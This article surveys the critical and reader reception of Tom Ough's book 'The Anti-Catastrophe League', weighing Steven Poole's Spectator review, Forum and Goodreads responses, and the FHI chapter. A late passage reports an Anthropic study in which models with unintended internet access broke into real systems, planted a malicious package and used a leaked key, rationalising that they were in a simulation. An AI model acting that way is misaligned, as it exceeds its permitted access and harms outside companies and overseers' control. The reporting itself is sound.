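# The Reception of Tom Ough's "The Anti-Catastrophe League"

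## The book and the record of its reception

*The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) is a non-fiction book by the British journalist Tom Ough about people who try to prevent global disasters, from asteroid strikes to dangerous artificial intelligence. The title is Ough's own name for these scientists, diplomats, engineers and philosophers, who belong to no common organisation. In Tremlett and Ough's *AMA* (2025), an online "ask me anything" session, Ough said that he had first proposed the title *The Doom Busters*, a pun on a 1950s British war film, but his agent had talked him out of it. Mudlark, an imprint of HarperCollins, published the 336-page hardback on 17 July 2025 at £22. HarperCollins scheduled the paperback for 16 July 2026 at £10.99, and the Borzoi Bookshop had it in stock by the end of August.

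Readers need two terms to follow the reviews. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity would recover. An existential catastrophe can leave survivors. A contributor to Five Books' *Existential Risks* imagines a few hundred people in the New Zealand wilderness who never get science and culture back. A solar storm that knocked out power grids across half the planet would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if civilisation never rebuilt.

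Reviewers do not always distinguish existential risks from GCRs. In *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, a review for the British weekly The Spectator, Steven Poole (2025) uses "existential risk" for both extinction and "a very bad few decades for billions of people", which is a GCR under the definitions above. This does little harm in a short review, but it matters when a critic ranks one danger above another, because the likelier catastrophe may not be the one from which humanity could never recover.

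Many of the people in the book have links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Several worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research institute at Oxford, which studied existential risk from 2005 until it closed in April 2024.

Ough read English at Oxford and then spent nearly seven years at The Telegraph, where, according to the podcast London Futurists, he was a staff feature-writer and commissioning editor. HarperCollins also lists The Times as a former employer and says he covered the dangers of AI as early as 2016, before most of the British press. He left The Telegraph in 2022 to work for an organisation that advises philanthropists. He has also done research for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and for Blueprint Biosecurity, which works on preventing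 pandemics, according to the notes to another podcast interview, Global's *THE ANTI-CATASTROPHE LEAGUE*. He is now senior editor at UnHerd, an online magazine, and co-hosts Anglofuturism, a podcast about Britain's place in the future. His author page, UnHerd's *Tom Ough*, lists an essay on re-engineering the climate published on the same day as the hardback.

HarperCollins promotes Ough as "embedded in this field", which seems fair, since he has done paid work in at least one of the areas he reports on, pandemic prevention. Praise from others in the field is therefore roughly to be expected, and it counts for less than the same praise from someone without such ties.

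### The fourteen chapters

Ough outlined the contents for the session with Tremlett. The introduction describes an interview with Andy Weber, an American diplomat who tracked down nuclear weapons material that Russia had lost control of after the Soviet collapse. Fourteen chapters follow, and then a conclusion called "Existential Hope".

The first three chapters cover natural hazards. The asteroid chapter begins in early nineteenth-century France, when belief in asteroids was unfashionable, and ends in 2022, when NASA crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos and changed its course. The chapter on solar storms centres on John Kappenman, who thinks civilisation would find it very hard to recover from a bad one. In his outline, Ough calls this risk "disputed" and Kappenman a "doubted prophet of doom". In the third chapter, Anders Sandberg, formerly of FHI, discusses whether engineers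 could tamper with a supervolcano to prevent a volcanic winter, in which ash and gas dim the sun for years.

Two chapters deal with nuclear war and its aftermath. One covers the origins of the weapons, compares their development with that of AI, and follows Rose Gottemoeller from her schooldays during the Cuban Missile Crisis to leading the American team that negotiated the last nuclear arms treaty with Russia. In the other, David Denkenberger of ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people if sunlight is blocked, discusses the logistics of this work and how it affects one's state of mind.

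Climate and energy also get two chapters. In the first, Ough complains about the neglect of nuclear power, looks at a company that makes fuel out of air, and interviews Andrew Song, whom he calls a "renegade" solar geoengineer. Solar geoengineers try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. The second chapter is entirely about geothermal power. It covers the Soviet Union's 12-kilometre-deep Kola borehole, a US government field laboratory, a site in Cornwall, and Quaise, a firm that hopes to bore through bedrock with beams of energy instead of drill bits.

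Chapter 8 is a history of FHI, expanded from an article Ough wrote for the magazine Asterisk in 2024. The next two chapters are about disease. In one, Ough imagines an engineered pathogen that escapes from a laboratory and does more damage than Covid-19, and considers defences such as far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air. The other covers the history of bioweapons programmes and the diplomacy of preventing pandemics.

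The next three chapters are about AI. The first covers AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Ough traces FHI's influence on alignment's early years and interviews Lee Sharkey and Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network. He also follows Buck Shlegeris, who left interpretability for AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if alignment has failed. The second chapter draws on insiders at 10 Downing Street and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI. The third is about whistleblowers. Chapter 14 is about ageing.

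By this count, three of the fourteen chapters are about AI, roughly a fifth of the book and the same number as for natural hazards. Including the FHI chapter raises the share to four of fourteen, or 29 per cent. Its inclusion is debatable, because the institute helped to start AI alignment as a field, but Ough's outline describes its subject as "more speculative risks" in general. Chapters differ in length, so the count is only a rough guide to how many pages each subject gets.

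Two of the fourteen fit awkwardly under the book's heading. Geothermal power is a remedy rather than a danger. Ageing kills nearly everyone, but one person at a time and without threatening humanity's survival, so it is neither an existential risk nor a GCR in the usual sense.

### Who responded

Few responses to the book have been published. Poole's is the only full press review now available. Toby Tremlett posted the session in which users asked Ough questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The book's Goodreads page has eight reviews by ordinary readers. The table gives word counts for the longer pieces, rounded to the nearest ten, and lists only the ties to Ough that the writers or HarperCollins disclose.

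| Response | Date | Length | Tie to Ough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Times | Unknown | 3 words, in publicity | Former employer |
| Unnamed reviewer | By 6 August 2025 | One remark, quoted by Ough | Unknown |
| Poole, The Spectator | 16 August 2025 | 870 words | None declared |
| Forum session, Tremlett and Ough | 31 July to 6 August 2025 | 30 comments | Ough wrote half of them |
| Gavin, Goodreads | 19 July 2025 | 310 words | Friend |
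| W.S. Luk, Goodreads | 26 July 2025 | 160 words | None declared |
| Ricardo Motti, Goodreads | 31 July 2025 | 20 words | None declared |
| Unnamed reader, Goodreads | 16 August 2025 | 250 words | None declared |
| Yates Buckley, Goodreads | 31 August 2025 | 120 words | None declared |
| joan, Goodreads | 26 December 2025 | 70 words | None declared |
| Matthew Tortora, Goodreads | 12 February 2026 | 250 words | None declared |
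| Mark Milne, Goodreads | 17 March 2026 | 430 words | None declared |

A review may have a connection to the author even when none is declared. The Spectator and UnHerd, for example, have had the same owner, the investor Paul Marshall, since 2024. Poole's review is critical enough that it hardly looks like a favour to a colleague, but readers weighing the only full press review should know about the shared ownership.

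The length of a review can also mislead. More than half of Gavin's is copied from the book, so his own opinion runs to little over a hundred words. Milne's attack on the book's treatment of climate change makes up about a quarter of the review text on Goodreads, so anyone who skims the page will get a more negative impression than the other seven reviews justify. Most users in the Forum session asked Ough questions without judging the book, so the session is better evidence of what interested them than of what they thought of his work.

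Ough also gave podcast interviews to London Futurists and Global. He appeared on Wondercast Studio's *A few ideas on avoiding extinction*, which praises his "humour and clarity", and on *#37 The Anti-Catastrophe League*, whose notes focus on ageing. These interviews belong with the publicity, because hosts who invite an author to discuss a new book are seldom hostile. David Wood, one of the London Futurists hosts, also runs a foundation devoted to extending human life, the subject of Ough's last chapter.

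### What the press quotations can bear

HarperCollins advertises the book with two quotations, one of which is "Consummate and thorough", from The Times. It gives no author, date or surrounding sentence for the phrase, and publishers naturally choose the most favourable words available. The quotation is evidence that The Times printed some praise, but it cannot support any claim about what the writer thought of Ough's arguments.

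The quotation from The Spectator is "Darkly entertaining", but the last sentence of Poole's review, as it stands online, has "entertainingly dark". The printed magazine may have had different wording, or the phrase may come from another item in it, so the mismatch doesn't prove a misquotation. The two phrases also mean much the same thing. Poole enjoyed the book and says Ough writes "with vim and colour". The quotation is too short to include his criticisms, which are that some of the jokes misfire and that there are "too many chapters" on people who fear AI.

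Poole's review exists in two versions. The Spectator Australia's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* (2025) is about 100 words longer than the British text. The extra words are all in the final paragraph, where Poole objects to how Ough reasons about rare natural disasters. This objection is his most direct challenge to one of Ough's own arguments, and it does not appear in the British version online.

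At least one more review appeared in the book's first weeks. On 6 August 2025, answering a question on the Forum, Ough mentioned an unnamed reviewer who did not share his excitement about geothermal power and had written that such things lay "beyond my natural curiosities". This was probably not Poole, who names the deep-drilling chapter as his favourite. His review also belongs to an issue dated ten days later, though magazines often put articles online early. The remark appears in neither version of his review, nor in the three Goodreads reviews posted by then. Nothing connects it with The Times or rules The Times out. The number of reviews outside Goodreads is therefore two if the remark and the publisher's quotation come from the same article, and three if they do not.

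### The Goodreads ratings

On 6 March 2026, Ough's book had 24 ratings on Goodreads, with a mean of 3.6 out of five stars. Two readers gave it five stars, thirteen gave four, seven gave three and two gave two. By 20 March, a 25th rating, the first of one star, had lowered the mean to 3.5. That rating was very probably Milne's, since his was the only review to appear between those dates.

One annoyed reader thus moved the average by a tenth of a star, so the average is weak evidence of what readers think of the book. If the 25 raters were a random sample of everyone who has read it, the 95 per cent margin of error would be nearly 0.4 of a star either way, and the true average could lie anywhere from about 3.1, which is lukewarm, to 3.9, which is fairly warm.

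People choose whether to rate a book on Goodreads, so those who rated this one are not a random sample of its readers. They may be more enthusiastic, more annoyed or closer to the author than the rest. The first person to post a review, two days after publication, was a friend of Ough's. Readers who got bored halfway through may never have left a rating. More ratings would reduce the margin of error but would not remove these possible biases. Few users had rated the book by March 2026, when five times as many (125) had marked it as one they wanted to read.

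Fifteen of the 25 raters gave the book four or five stars and three gave it two or fewer, so most of those who rated it liked it. The written reviews are more useful than the stars because they give reasons, which readers can check against the book no matter who the reviewer is.

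## Does the book give too much room to AI?

Steven Poole thinks the book gives too much room to AI, and he spends the first five paragraphs of his Spectator review on the subject. He begins with p(doom), a person's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Poole calls this pseudo-scientific and compares it to "blindfold darts", because nobody agrees on how to work out the odds of a one-off catastrophe. He also says nobody knows how to build an artificial superintelligence or how one would behave, so people who put numbers on the danger are going by the feeling they get from the latest chatbot.

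Poole then turns to the people who hold these fears and says they "probably" belong to just another apocalyptic cult. He mentions believers who see no point in having children, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on the dangers of AI, who advises the young, "Don't expect a long life." Poole adds that nobody in the book seems bothered by the damage AI is already doing to students' ability to think, to courts where lawyers cite invented cases, and to artists, whose work feeds "giant plagiarism machines". He thinks the other dangers in the book, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, are much more serious.

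Together these remarks make a stronger argument than any of them does alone. The book has only fourteen chapters, and a sensible author would divide them according to the evidence for each danger. The case that AI could cause human extinction consists of reasoning about a machine that nobody has built. Many of the people who find it convincing have worked together, and some have made careers of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Every chapter about them takes the place of one about a danger that has already occurred, such as an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption.

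Poole likes most of the book. He is amused when Ough likens the Earth, with its long history of impacts, to a "coconut shy", the fairground stall where people throw balls at coconuts. He winces at some of the other jokes, such as the description of Hollywood as "that ever-reliable purveyor of public collective-consciousness epiphenomena". His complaint about AI deserves a proper answer because it is unlikely to come from a general dislike of the book.

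### Ranking dangers without odds

Poole says that AI is less dangerous than an asteroid, but nobody is in a position to say that if everyone is just guessing about AI. Calling something "much more dangerous" is a judgement about how likely it is and how much harm it would do. No harm is much greater than extinction, so his ranking has to rest mostly on likelihood. He begins by mocking p(doom), but ends by telling readers that theirs may now be "very low" for AI and higher for other catastrophes.

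His best reply would be that asteroids and eruptions leave a physical record. Geologists can date and count craters and layers of ash, then work out roughly how often such things happen. Nobody can do this for superintelligence. That difference is real, but it doesn't cover his whole list. There has never been a nuclear winter or a pandemic from an engineered germ, so for those he would have to argue that the weapons and laboratory tools already exist. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rest on a record of past events. The lack of a record also makes the odds of an AI catastrophe unknown rather than low.

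Poole also objects to Ough's treatment of natural disasters, for which the record suggests low odds. In a closing passage that appears only in The Spectator Australia, he criticizes Ough for treating them as a problem for our descendants. In Poole's paraphrase, Ough reasons that such disasters come only once every 10,000 or 100 million years, so people alive now are fairly safe. Poole calls this "irrational", saying that no law makes disasters follow a regular pattern and that one "could easily happen tomorrow".

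Suppose a disaster strikes at random, at a steady average rate of once every T years. The chance of at least one in the next t years is then 1 − e^(−t/T), which is very close to t/T when t is much smaller than T. Poole offers his two figures only as illustrations, but they are good enough to test the argument.

| Average gap between disasters | Chance tomorrow | Chance in the next century | Chance in the next 10,000 years |
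|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 1 in 3.7 million | About 1% | 63% |
| 100 million years | 1 in 37 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |

Poole is right that disasters don't follow a timetable. In this model the chance of an eruption tomorrow is the same whether the last one was a century ago or 20,000 years ago. But Ough's conclusion that people are fairly safe at present requires only a low rate, and most people wouldn't say that something with a one in 3.7 million chance of happening tomorrow could "easily" happen. A stronger objection would be that the rate itself may be wrong. If big eruptions came every 1,000 years instead of every 10,000, the chance of one this century would be nearly 10 per cent, though the chance of one tomorrow would still be only 1 in 365,000.

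Ough's other conclusion, that these are problems for later generations, is weaker. Using the shorter of the two gaps, the chance of a big eruption this century is about 1 per cent. But even that chance of a volcanic winter is well worth spending money on now, especially if, as Poole reports, scientists monitor only 30 per cent of the world's active volcanoes.

The same arithmetic is a problem for Poole's ranking. On his longer figure, the chance of a huge asteroid strike this century is one in a million. To rank AI extinction below that, he would have to be more than 99.9999 per cent sure that AI will not kill everyone by 2125, and nobody who thinks the whole subject is guesswork can be that sure. His ranking is easier to defend for lesser catastrophes. A sceptic might reasonably put the chance that AI causes one this century at under 1 per cent, and so below the chance of a big eruption,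 though that number would still be a guess.

Even so, p(doom) fails as a measurement. A person who says 0.1 has no agreed method for arriving at that figure, and someone else with the same information may say 0.001. Poole is right to object to the false precision, but the objection applies as much to confident low estimates as to confident high ones.

### The cult and the present harms

The cult comparison is harder to test because it concerns the believers more than the belief. Ough's chapter on FHI gives it some support. Fans of the institute turned one of Bostrom's poems into a club anthem. Bostrom kept a score for the institute on a whiteboard, and his staff believed he changed it at night when nobody else was around. But Ough also quotes former colleagues who criticise Bostrom by name, and Bostrom himself on "how profoundly we are in the dark", an admission that would be unusual for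 a cult leader. People can also hold a true belief in a cultish way, so the comparison is a reason to distrust the believers' confidence but has little bearing on whether a very capable AI would be dangerous.

Poole's claim that nobody in the book seems bothered by present harms is too sweeping. Owain Evans, one of the FHI researchers Ough describes, worked with two younger scholars on a test of whether AI systems' answers are true, a problem similar to the lawyers' invented cases. AISI, the subject of the twelfth chapter, has a team that studies the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

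When a user on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Ough what people in AI safety get wrong, he answered that AI might pose no existential risk and still produce a world that nobody would want. He thinks recommender algorithms, which choose what people see online, already exploit their users and could get worse as AI grows more powerful. He wanted more attention for AI that helps people lead fulfilling lives, though he had no idea what it would look like. Poole's complaint is similar, but Ough made these remarks outside the book, so they don't answer a criticism of its chapters.

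### Why the AI Safety Institute changed its name

Poole notes that the government renamed the AI Safety Institute when it announced that Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude, would help to "enhance public services". "Presumably", he writes, Anthropic disliked the implication that AI might be unsafe. This suggestion can be checked against official documents.

He is right about the timing. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release of 14 February 2025, covers both the new name and the agreement, and the phrase about public services comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the release attributes the name to the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. In the release, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary,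 said the institute's work "won't change". The government's Sovereign AI unit, not the institute, had negotiated the agreement, and Amodei promised to keep working with the institute to evaluate AI's capabilities.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) repeated the official reason in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. In a ministerial statement the same day, the government said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). This makes it less likely that ministers changed the name to spare Anthropic any talk of unsafe AI. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, took the new name to mean a significant change of approach, but even he described it as separate from the deal.

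Governments do not always give their real reasons, and someone at Anthropic may have complained in private. But Poole's only evidence is the coincidence of dates, and he acknowledges the uncertainty by writing "presumably". He also missed a sentence in the press release that would have supported his argument better. Bias in AI systems is a present harm, and the government said there that the institute, its main AI testing body, "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

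### The Future of Humanity Institute chapter

Bostrom's institute is the first subject that Poole says gets too much space. Ough's chapter on it contains his best case for taking these people seriously, and that case does not depend on AI being likely to kill anyone.

According to Ough, the institute began in 2005 with enough money to fund a few people for three years. This was a small part of a gift of more than £70 million to Oxford from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. Its early work was mostly on the ethics of improving human bodies and minds. In the early 2010s Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew into the whole book. He published it as *Superintelligence*, a bestseller that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised. Poole's complaint about Ough would apply better to Bostrom, who dropped the other risks from his book to focus on AI.

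Ough then lists what came of it. After a period at FHI, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Ough writes that every major language model relies on it. With Evans and others, Katja Grace started AI Impacts, which gathers experts' forecasts about AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI grew out of the institute, and dozens of former staff now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Even a journalist who thought these researchers' fears absurd could find the researchers worth a chapter, because they helped shape a technology that many people use.

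It is less clear how much credit FHI itself deserves. Leike and Christiano did that work after their time there, and they might have done it anyway. Ough admits that the world would still have invented AI governance without the institute, only later and with fewer trained people. He also suggests that Bostrom may have done harm. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, admired *Superintelligence*, and he and other chief executives might have been slower to see the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Carla Cremer, a former FHI scholar, told Ough that much of the institute's research was "of low quality and maybe even harmful". She thinks it is a mistake to treat risks such as AI and disease separately, when the same institutions and incentives may be driving several of them.

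The rest of the chapter describes the institute's decline and closure. Oxford froze its hiring in late 2020. Staff complained that it had taken 308 emails to receive one small grant, while the university objected to their using Gmail and travelling without risk assessments. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas and criticised his management. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email from 1996 in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. It closed the institute the following April because, according to Bostrom, the university lacked the capacity to manage it.

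Readers on Goodreads disagreed sharply about this chapter. Matthew Tortora thought the book "really opens up" here after a slow start. An unnamed reader, who also objected to Ough's energy chapters, started skimming. This reader found it odd that Ough had written mainly about internal politics, and asked how seriously to take big thinkers "who didn't have the wit to hire a competent office manager". Ricardo Motti was exhausted after eight chapters, at the end of this one and before the three on AI. He was tired of the apocalypse in general as well as AI.

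The unnamed reader has a point about the balance. About a quarter of the chapter's 32 pages cover the quarrel with Oxford and the closure, and much of the rest covers personalities and office life, while the technical work on alignment gets roughly a paragraph. The joke about the office manager is less fair. FHI had capable administrators, including a Yale law graduate who started out replacing the paper in the coffee machine. Tanya Singh, who ran much of the operation, left in June 2022 while the hiring freeze was still in force, and the philosophy faculty lent a part-timer who covered a fraction of her hours.

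Cremer's version of this criticism is harder to dismiss. She told Ough that Bostrom had overridden the signs of trouble at his own institute, and that stubbornness suits a philosopher better than the head of an organisation in a politically risky position. A footnote in the chapter strengthens her case. When FHI staff listed the things that might destroy the institute in 2019, many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", the phrase later used in the closure statement. They foresaw the disaster but failed to prevent it, even though preventing disasters was their subject. That is a good reason to doubt FHI as a guide to dealing with governments and universities, but a poor reason to reject its arguments about AI, which don't depend on Bostrom's relations with the faculty.

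### What has happened since the review

Poole's August 2025 description of AI as a machine for recombining copied work has aged worst. In August 2026 the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that a result by Claude about prime numbers seemed to supply "a new real idea". That November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the primes that had stood since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that computers can check, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reckons that it is probably longer than everything people had written in Lean before. The next day Lean users certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

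Alpöge did contribute, but *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude cannot have copied a proof that nobody had found. Someone could still call it recombination, but mathematicians also build on known methods, so the word would not be much of an insult. The proof does not affect Poole's separate charge that companies illegally took books and artwork to train their systems. Skill at mathematics, however great, also does not show whether an AI system would harm people.

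The cult comparison has also become harder to defend. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development, though not yet asking anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In the letter, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance "beyond our ability to understand or control" it. These are rivals with a great deal of money at stake, far from a fringe sect. They could still be wrong, and people who build a technology have reasons to talk up its power. Their warning is also about losing control of AI, which could have many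 outcomes short of extinction.

The most direct evidence on how advanced AI behaves is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. It describes how four of the company's models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on the public site from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

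Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers reran the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later simulated version, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

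In 2025 Poole could fairly say that people were relying on their impressions of chatbots. A year later, researchers had logs and repeatable experiments, and real companies had been harmed. Loss of control is therefore one of the present harms he wanted the book to take seriously. Three AI chapters out of fourteen now seem a modest share, even for a reader who thinks extinction is a fantasy.

The incidents resemble Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, described in the FHI chapter, in which an AI told to improve a paperclip factory turns the whole Earth over to making paperclips because its task includes no instruction to stop. Seth Baum, a risk researcher whom Ough interviewed, thought this picture was out of date, though he allowed that the technology might move back towards it. The Claude models also did damage while single-mindedly pursuing an assigned task. But Anthropic found no sign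 that they had hidden what they did, worked together or had any goal beyond solving the exercise, and some of them tried to stop. To wipe out humanity, an AI would have to keep going against determined human resistance, and nothing in these incidents came close to that.

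## How effective altruists and existential-risk researchers responded

Steven Poole wrote about effective altruists as an outsider, but members of the movement could respond themselves when Ough answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum on the evening of 6 August 2025. The session's post reached a score of 58, which suggests that a fair number of people were pleased to see him there, although votes from established users count for more.

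### What Forum members asked

Seven users posted twelve comments containing questions, five of which came from Oscar Sykes. Tremlett copied in two more from elsewhere online. Nobody mentioned having read the book, which had been out for just under three weeks. The closest thing to a verdict in Tremlett and Ough is Angelina Li's remark that the chapter titles, which were included in the announcement, "are amazing".

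Most of the users asked for advice or opinions. Sarah Bluhm asked how a young effective altruist might get into journalism, perhaps to cover insect welfare or wild animal suffering. Ough replied that editors want stories nobody has told yet, and that an interesting topic is not enough without new reporting. When Agnes Stenlund asked for tips on writing about the movement's ideas, he told her to explain them as she would in the pub, and said EA writing can be too "prolix and abstract" even for effective altruists.

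Alejandro Acelas asked how the movement could work with the British "progress" community, which wants faster economic and technological growth. Ough thought the two groups had much in common, including a liking for numbers and an interest in AI. When Anna Weldon asked who should govern geoengineering, he said the question was a little beyond his expertise, but he doubted that everyone on Earth would ever get a vote on cooling the planet. He also pointed out that several recent successes of British government, including AISI and the vaccines taskforce, had developed outside the normal bureaucracy.

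The questioners treated Ough as a useful contact. The highest-scoring question, with more than twice the points of any other, came from a user called PhilZ, who asked what British journalists think of EA. Tremlett had suggested some harder questions, such as which past articles Ough would now retract, but nobody asked that one. Sykes came closest to challenging him when he asked what the AI safety community gets wrong, though even that question invited Ough to criticise other people.

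### What Ough said about effective altruism

Ough told PhilZ that most British journalists probably still don't know what effective altruism is, and that some of those who do will think at once of Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried was a cryptocurrency billionaire who planned to give a fortune to the movement's causes, until his business collapsed in late 2022 and his customers learned that he had swindled them. Ough said other journalists see longtermists, who believe that protecting and improving the far future is the main moral task of our time, as "sci-fi fantasists doing the bidding of Big Tech". Some, he added, feel kindly towards effective altruists but don't share their outlook. He suggested asking his colleagues, when he wasn't around, what they thought of the book.

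This is one journalist's impression, though he is well placed to judge. Poole's comparison of people worried about AI to a cult is close to the fantasist view. Ough (2025) gives an example of the Big Tech charge in *The Misfit Prodigy*, his chapter on FHI. He quotes a Guardian headline that described Bostrom as an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher" because of what Ough says was a single donation, and he calls Musk the newspaper's "favourite folk devil".

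When Sykes asked what he hoped to achieve with the book, Ough said he had no particular goals for it and called it "a work of journalism rather than activism", apart from some "loose talk" about the stupidity of not building more nuclear power stations. That seems right if activism means recruiting people or campaigning for a law. But the subtitle, *The Pioneers and Visionaries on a Quest to Save the World*, presents its subjects' work as worthwhile, and a reader who doubts this should not expect a neutral assessment.

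Ough made his sharpest criticism of effective altruism (EA) in the last answer of the evening, when Sykes asked what EA gets wrong and Anglofuturism gets right, and the reverse. Anglofuturists imagine a technologically advanced Britain that keeps its heritage, and Ough joked elsewhere in the session about a "Bishopric of Mars". In his answer, he said EA is not very good at "envisaging futures people actually want to live in". He thought Anglofuturism did much better because it draws on older styles and responds to people's natural attachment to their kin.

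He then described how an effective altruist might reply. Someone who is truly impartial would be unimpressed by a worldview based partly on kinship, and could also find Anglofuturism "overly whimsical in a world that's on fire". The objection about whimsy is less serious, since a person can enjoy the idea of bishops on Mars and still give money to malaria charities. The objection about kinship is closer to the core of EA, which Ough explains in the FHI chapter through Peter Singer's argument that anyone willing to ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also spend the price of the coat to save a child far away. If distance doesn't affect what we owe a child, nationality presumably doesn't either. Effective altruists and Anglofuturists could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whose future to work for.

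Ough's criticism of EA seems only partly fair. Bostrom's last book, *Deep Utopia*, is about a world in which superintelligent AI has gone well, and he told Ough that he had put off describing the benefits because the dangers seemed more urgent. Ough also took the title of his own hopeful ending from these circles. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, his 2024 Asterisk article that grew into the chapter, lists "existential hope" among the ideas that FHI staff helped to develop. So researchers close to the movement have thought about good futures, but those in the chapter include people uploading their minds to computers and descendants who harness whole galaxies for computing power. Few people would feel at home in such futures, which was the other half of Ough's complaint.

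### A review from a friend

Neither the Forum nor LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and AI risk, seems to have an independent review of the book, though a researcher may have written one in a newsletter. LessWrong users paid more attention to an earlier book by a British journalist, *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* (Chivers, 2019), which described their community and its fear of AI. They had a *Discussion thread* for it, and one member wrote a *Book review*, admitting to knowing many of the people in the book.

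LessWrong users had an obvious reason to discuss a book about themselves, but they had been able to read most of its FHI material since November 2024. The LessWrong post *Looking back on the Future of Humanity Institute* shared the Asterisk article and a list of teasers borrowed from Ough, such as the ingredients of Bostrom's vegetable smoothie, without giving an opinion of the article. Some users may have felt that they already knew the part of the book that concerned them most, but this is a guess.

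The most developed favourable review by someone who knows the field is the one "Gavin" posted on Goodreads on 19 July 2025. He discloses at the end that Ough is a friend. He calls the book "quite beautiful" and is struck most by its lightness. Although the subject is "nearly the worst things that can happen", he found the writing full of "curiosity and fondness".

Gavin also values the book as "a rare fresh look without baggage". He thinks most recent discussion of existential risk has been political, gossipy or "haunted", with people sneering at "decels", meaning those who want to slow AI down, or dismissing researchers as the ones Bankman-Fried liked. He thinks Ough avoids this baggage because he has no such slights to answer.

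The FHI chapter is indeed light. When Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg lodged with the philosopher Derek Parfit, a mouse ate the household's food and evaded their "ethical, but ineffective" traps. Sandberg eventually killed it by accident while taking out the rubbish, and buried it behind the Ashmolean Museum. But the chapter also contains gossip. Ough repeats a rumour that Bostrom once did stand-up comedy, and describes FHI staff travelling back and forth to the Bahamas in the summer of 2022 while Bankman-Fried planned his giving there. Gavin's praise therefore makes more sense as a remark about tone. Ough covers the scandals but mostly sounds as if he bears no grudge, except in his jibe at The Guardian.

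For contrast, Gavin mentions "Chivers getting soulful and shaken-up". He doesn't name the book, but the same Goodreads account reviewed Chivers's book in June 2019 and quoted the scene Gavin must have in mind. In it, Chivers is trying to work out why he resists the arguments about AI. He can picture his children growing up in a world damaged by climate change, as well-off Westerners with jobs and lives much like his own, but he can't picture their lives after advanced AI arrives or advise them on how to live, and he finds that he is crying.

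Those tears are useful to a reader. According to Gavin's review, Chivers started out thinking the chance of an AI catastrophe was under 1 per cent and finished at about 14 per cent, so a sceptical reader can follow how he changed his mind and see where the reasoning is weak. Ough had been writing about the danger since 2016 and needed less persuading. His cheerfulness makes a grim subject easier to read about, but a reader trying to decide how frightened to be may get more help from Chivers.

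The two reviews also give a rough idea of how much friendship may have mattered. Gavin recommended Chivers's book to everyone but still found plenty wrong with it. He thought it gave Eliezer Yudkowsky too much space and Sandberg and Katja Grace too little. He also corrected a factual slip and objected that Chivers took his 14 per cent from surveys of researchers instead of weighing the arguments himself. He finds no fault with Ough's book. Perhaps it suited him better, since every passage he copied out comes from the FHI chapter, in which Sandberg is a leading character, Grace gets credit for her work and Yudkowsky appears only briefly. But people also go easy on their friends. Gavin's description of the book's tone is much more useful than his silence about its faults, because anyone can check the description against the text.

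### The chapter on Bostrom's website

Bostrom hosts the whole FHI chapter on his personal website, with Ough's permission and links to two shops that sell the book, so he is unlikely to see it as a malicious attack. Yet it includes much that he might have preferred to forget, such as his racist email of 1996 and a former scholar's complaint about his autocratic leadership. He may consider the chapter fair without agreeing with every line, or he may feel that a chapter that says he "indisputably changed the world" is good publicity on balance.

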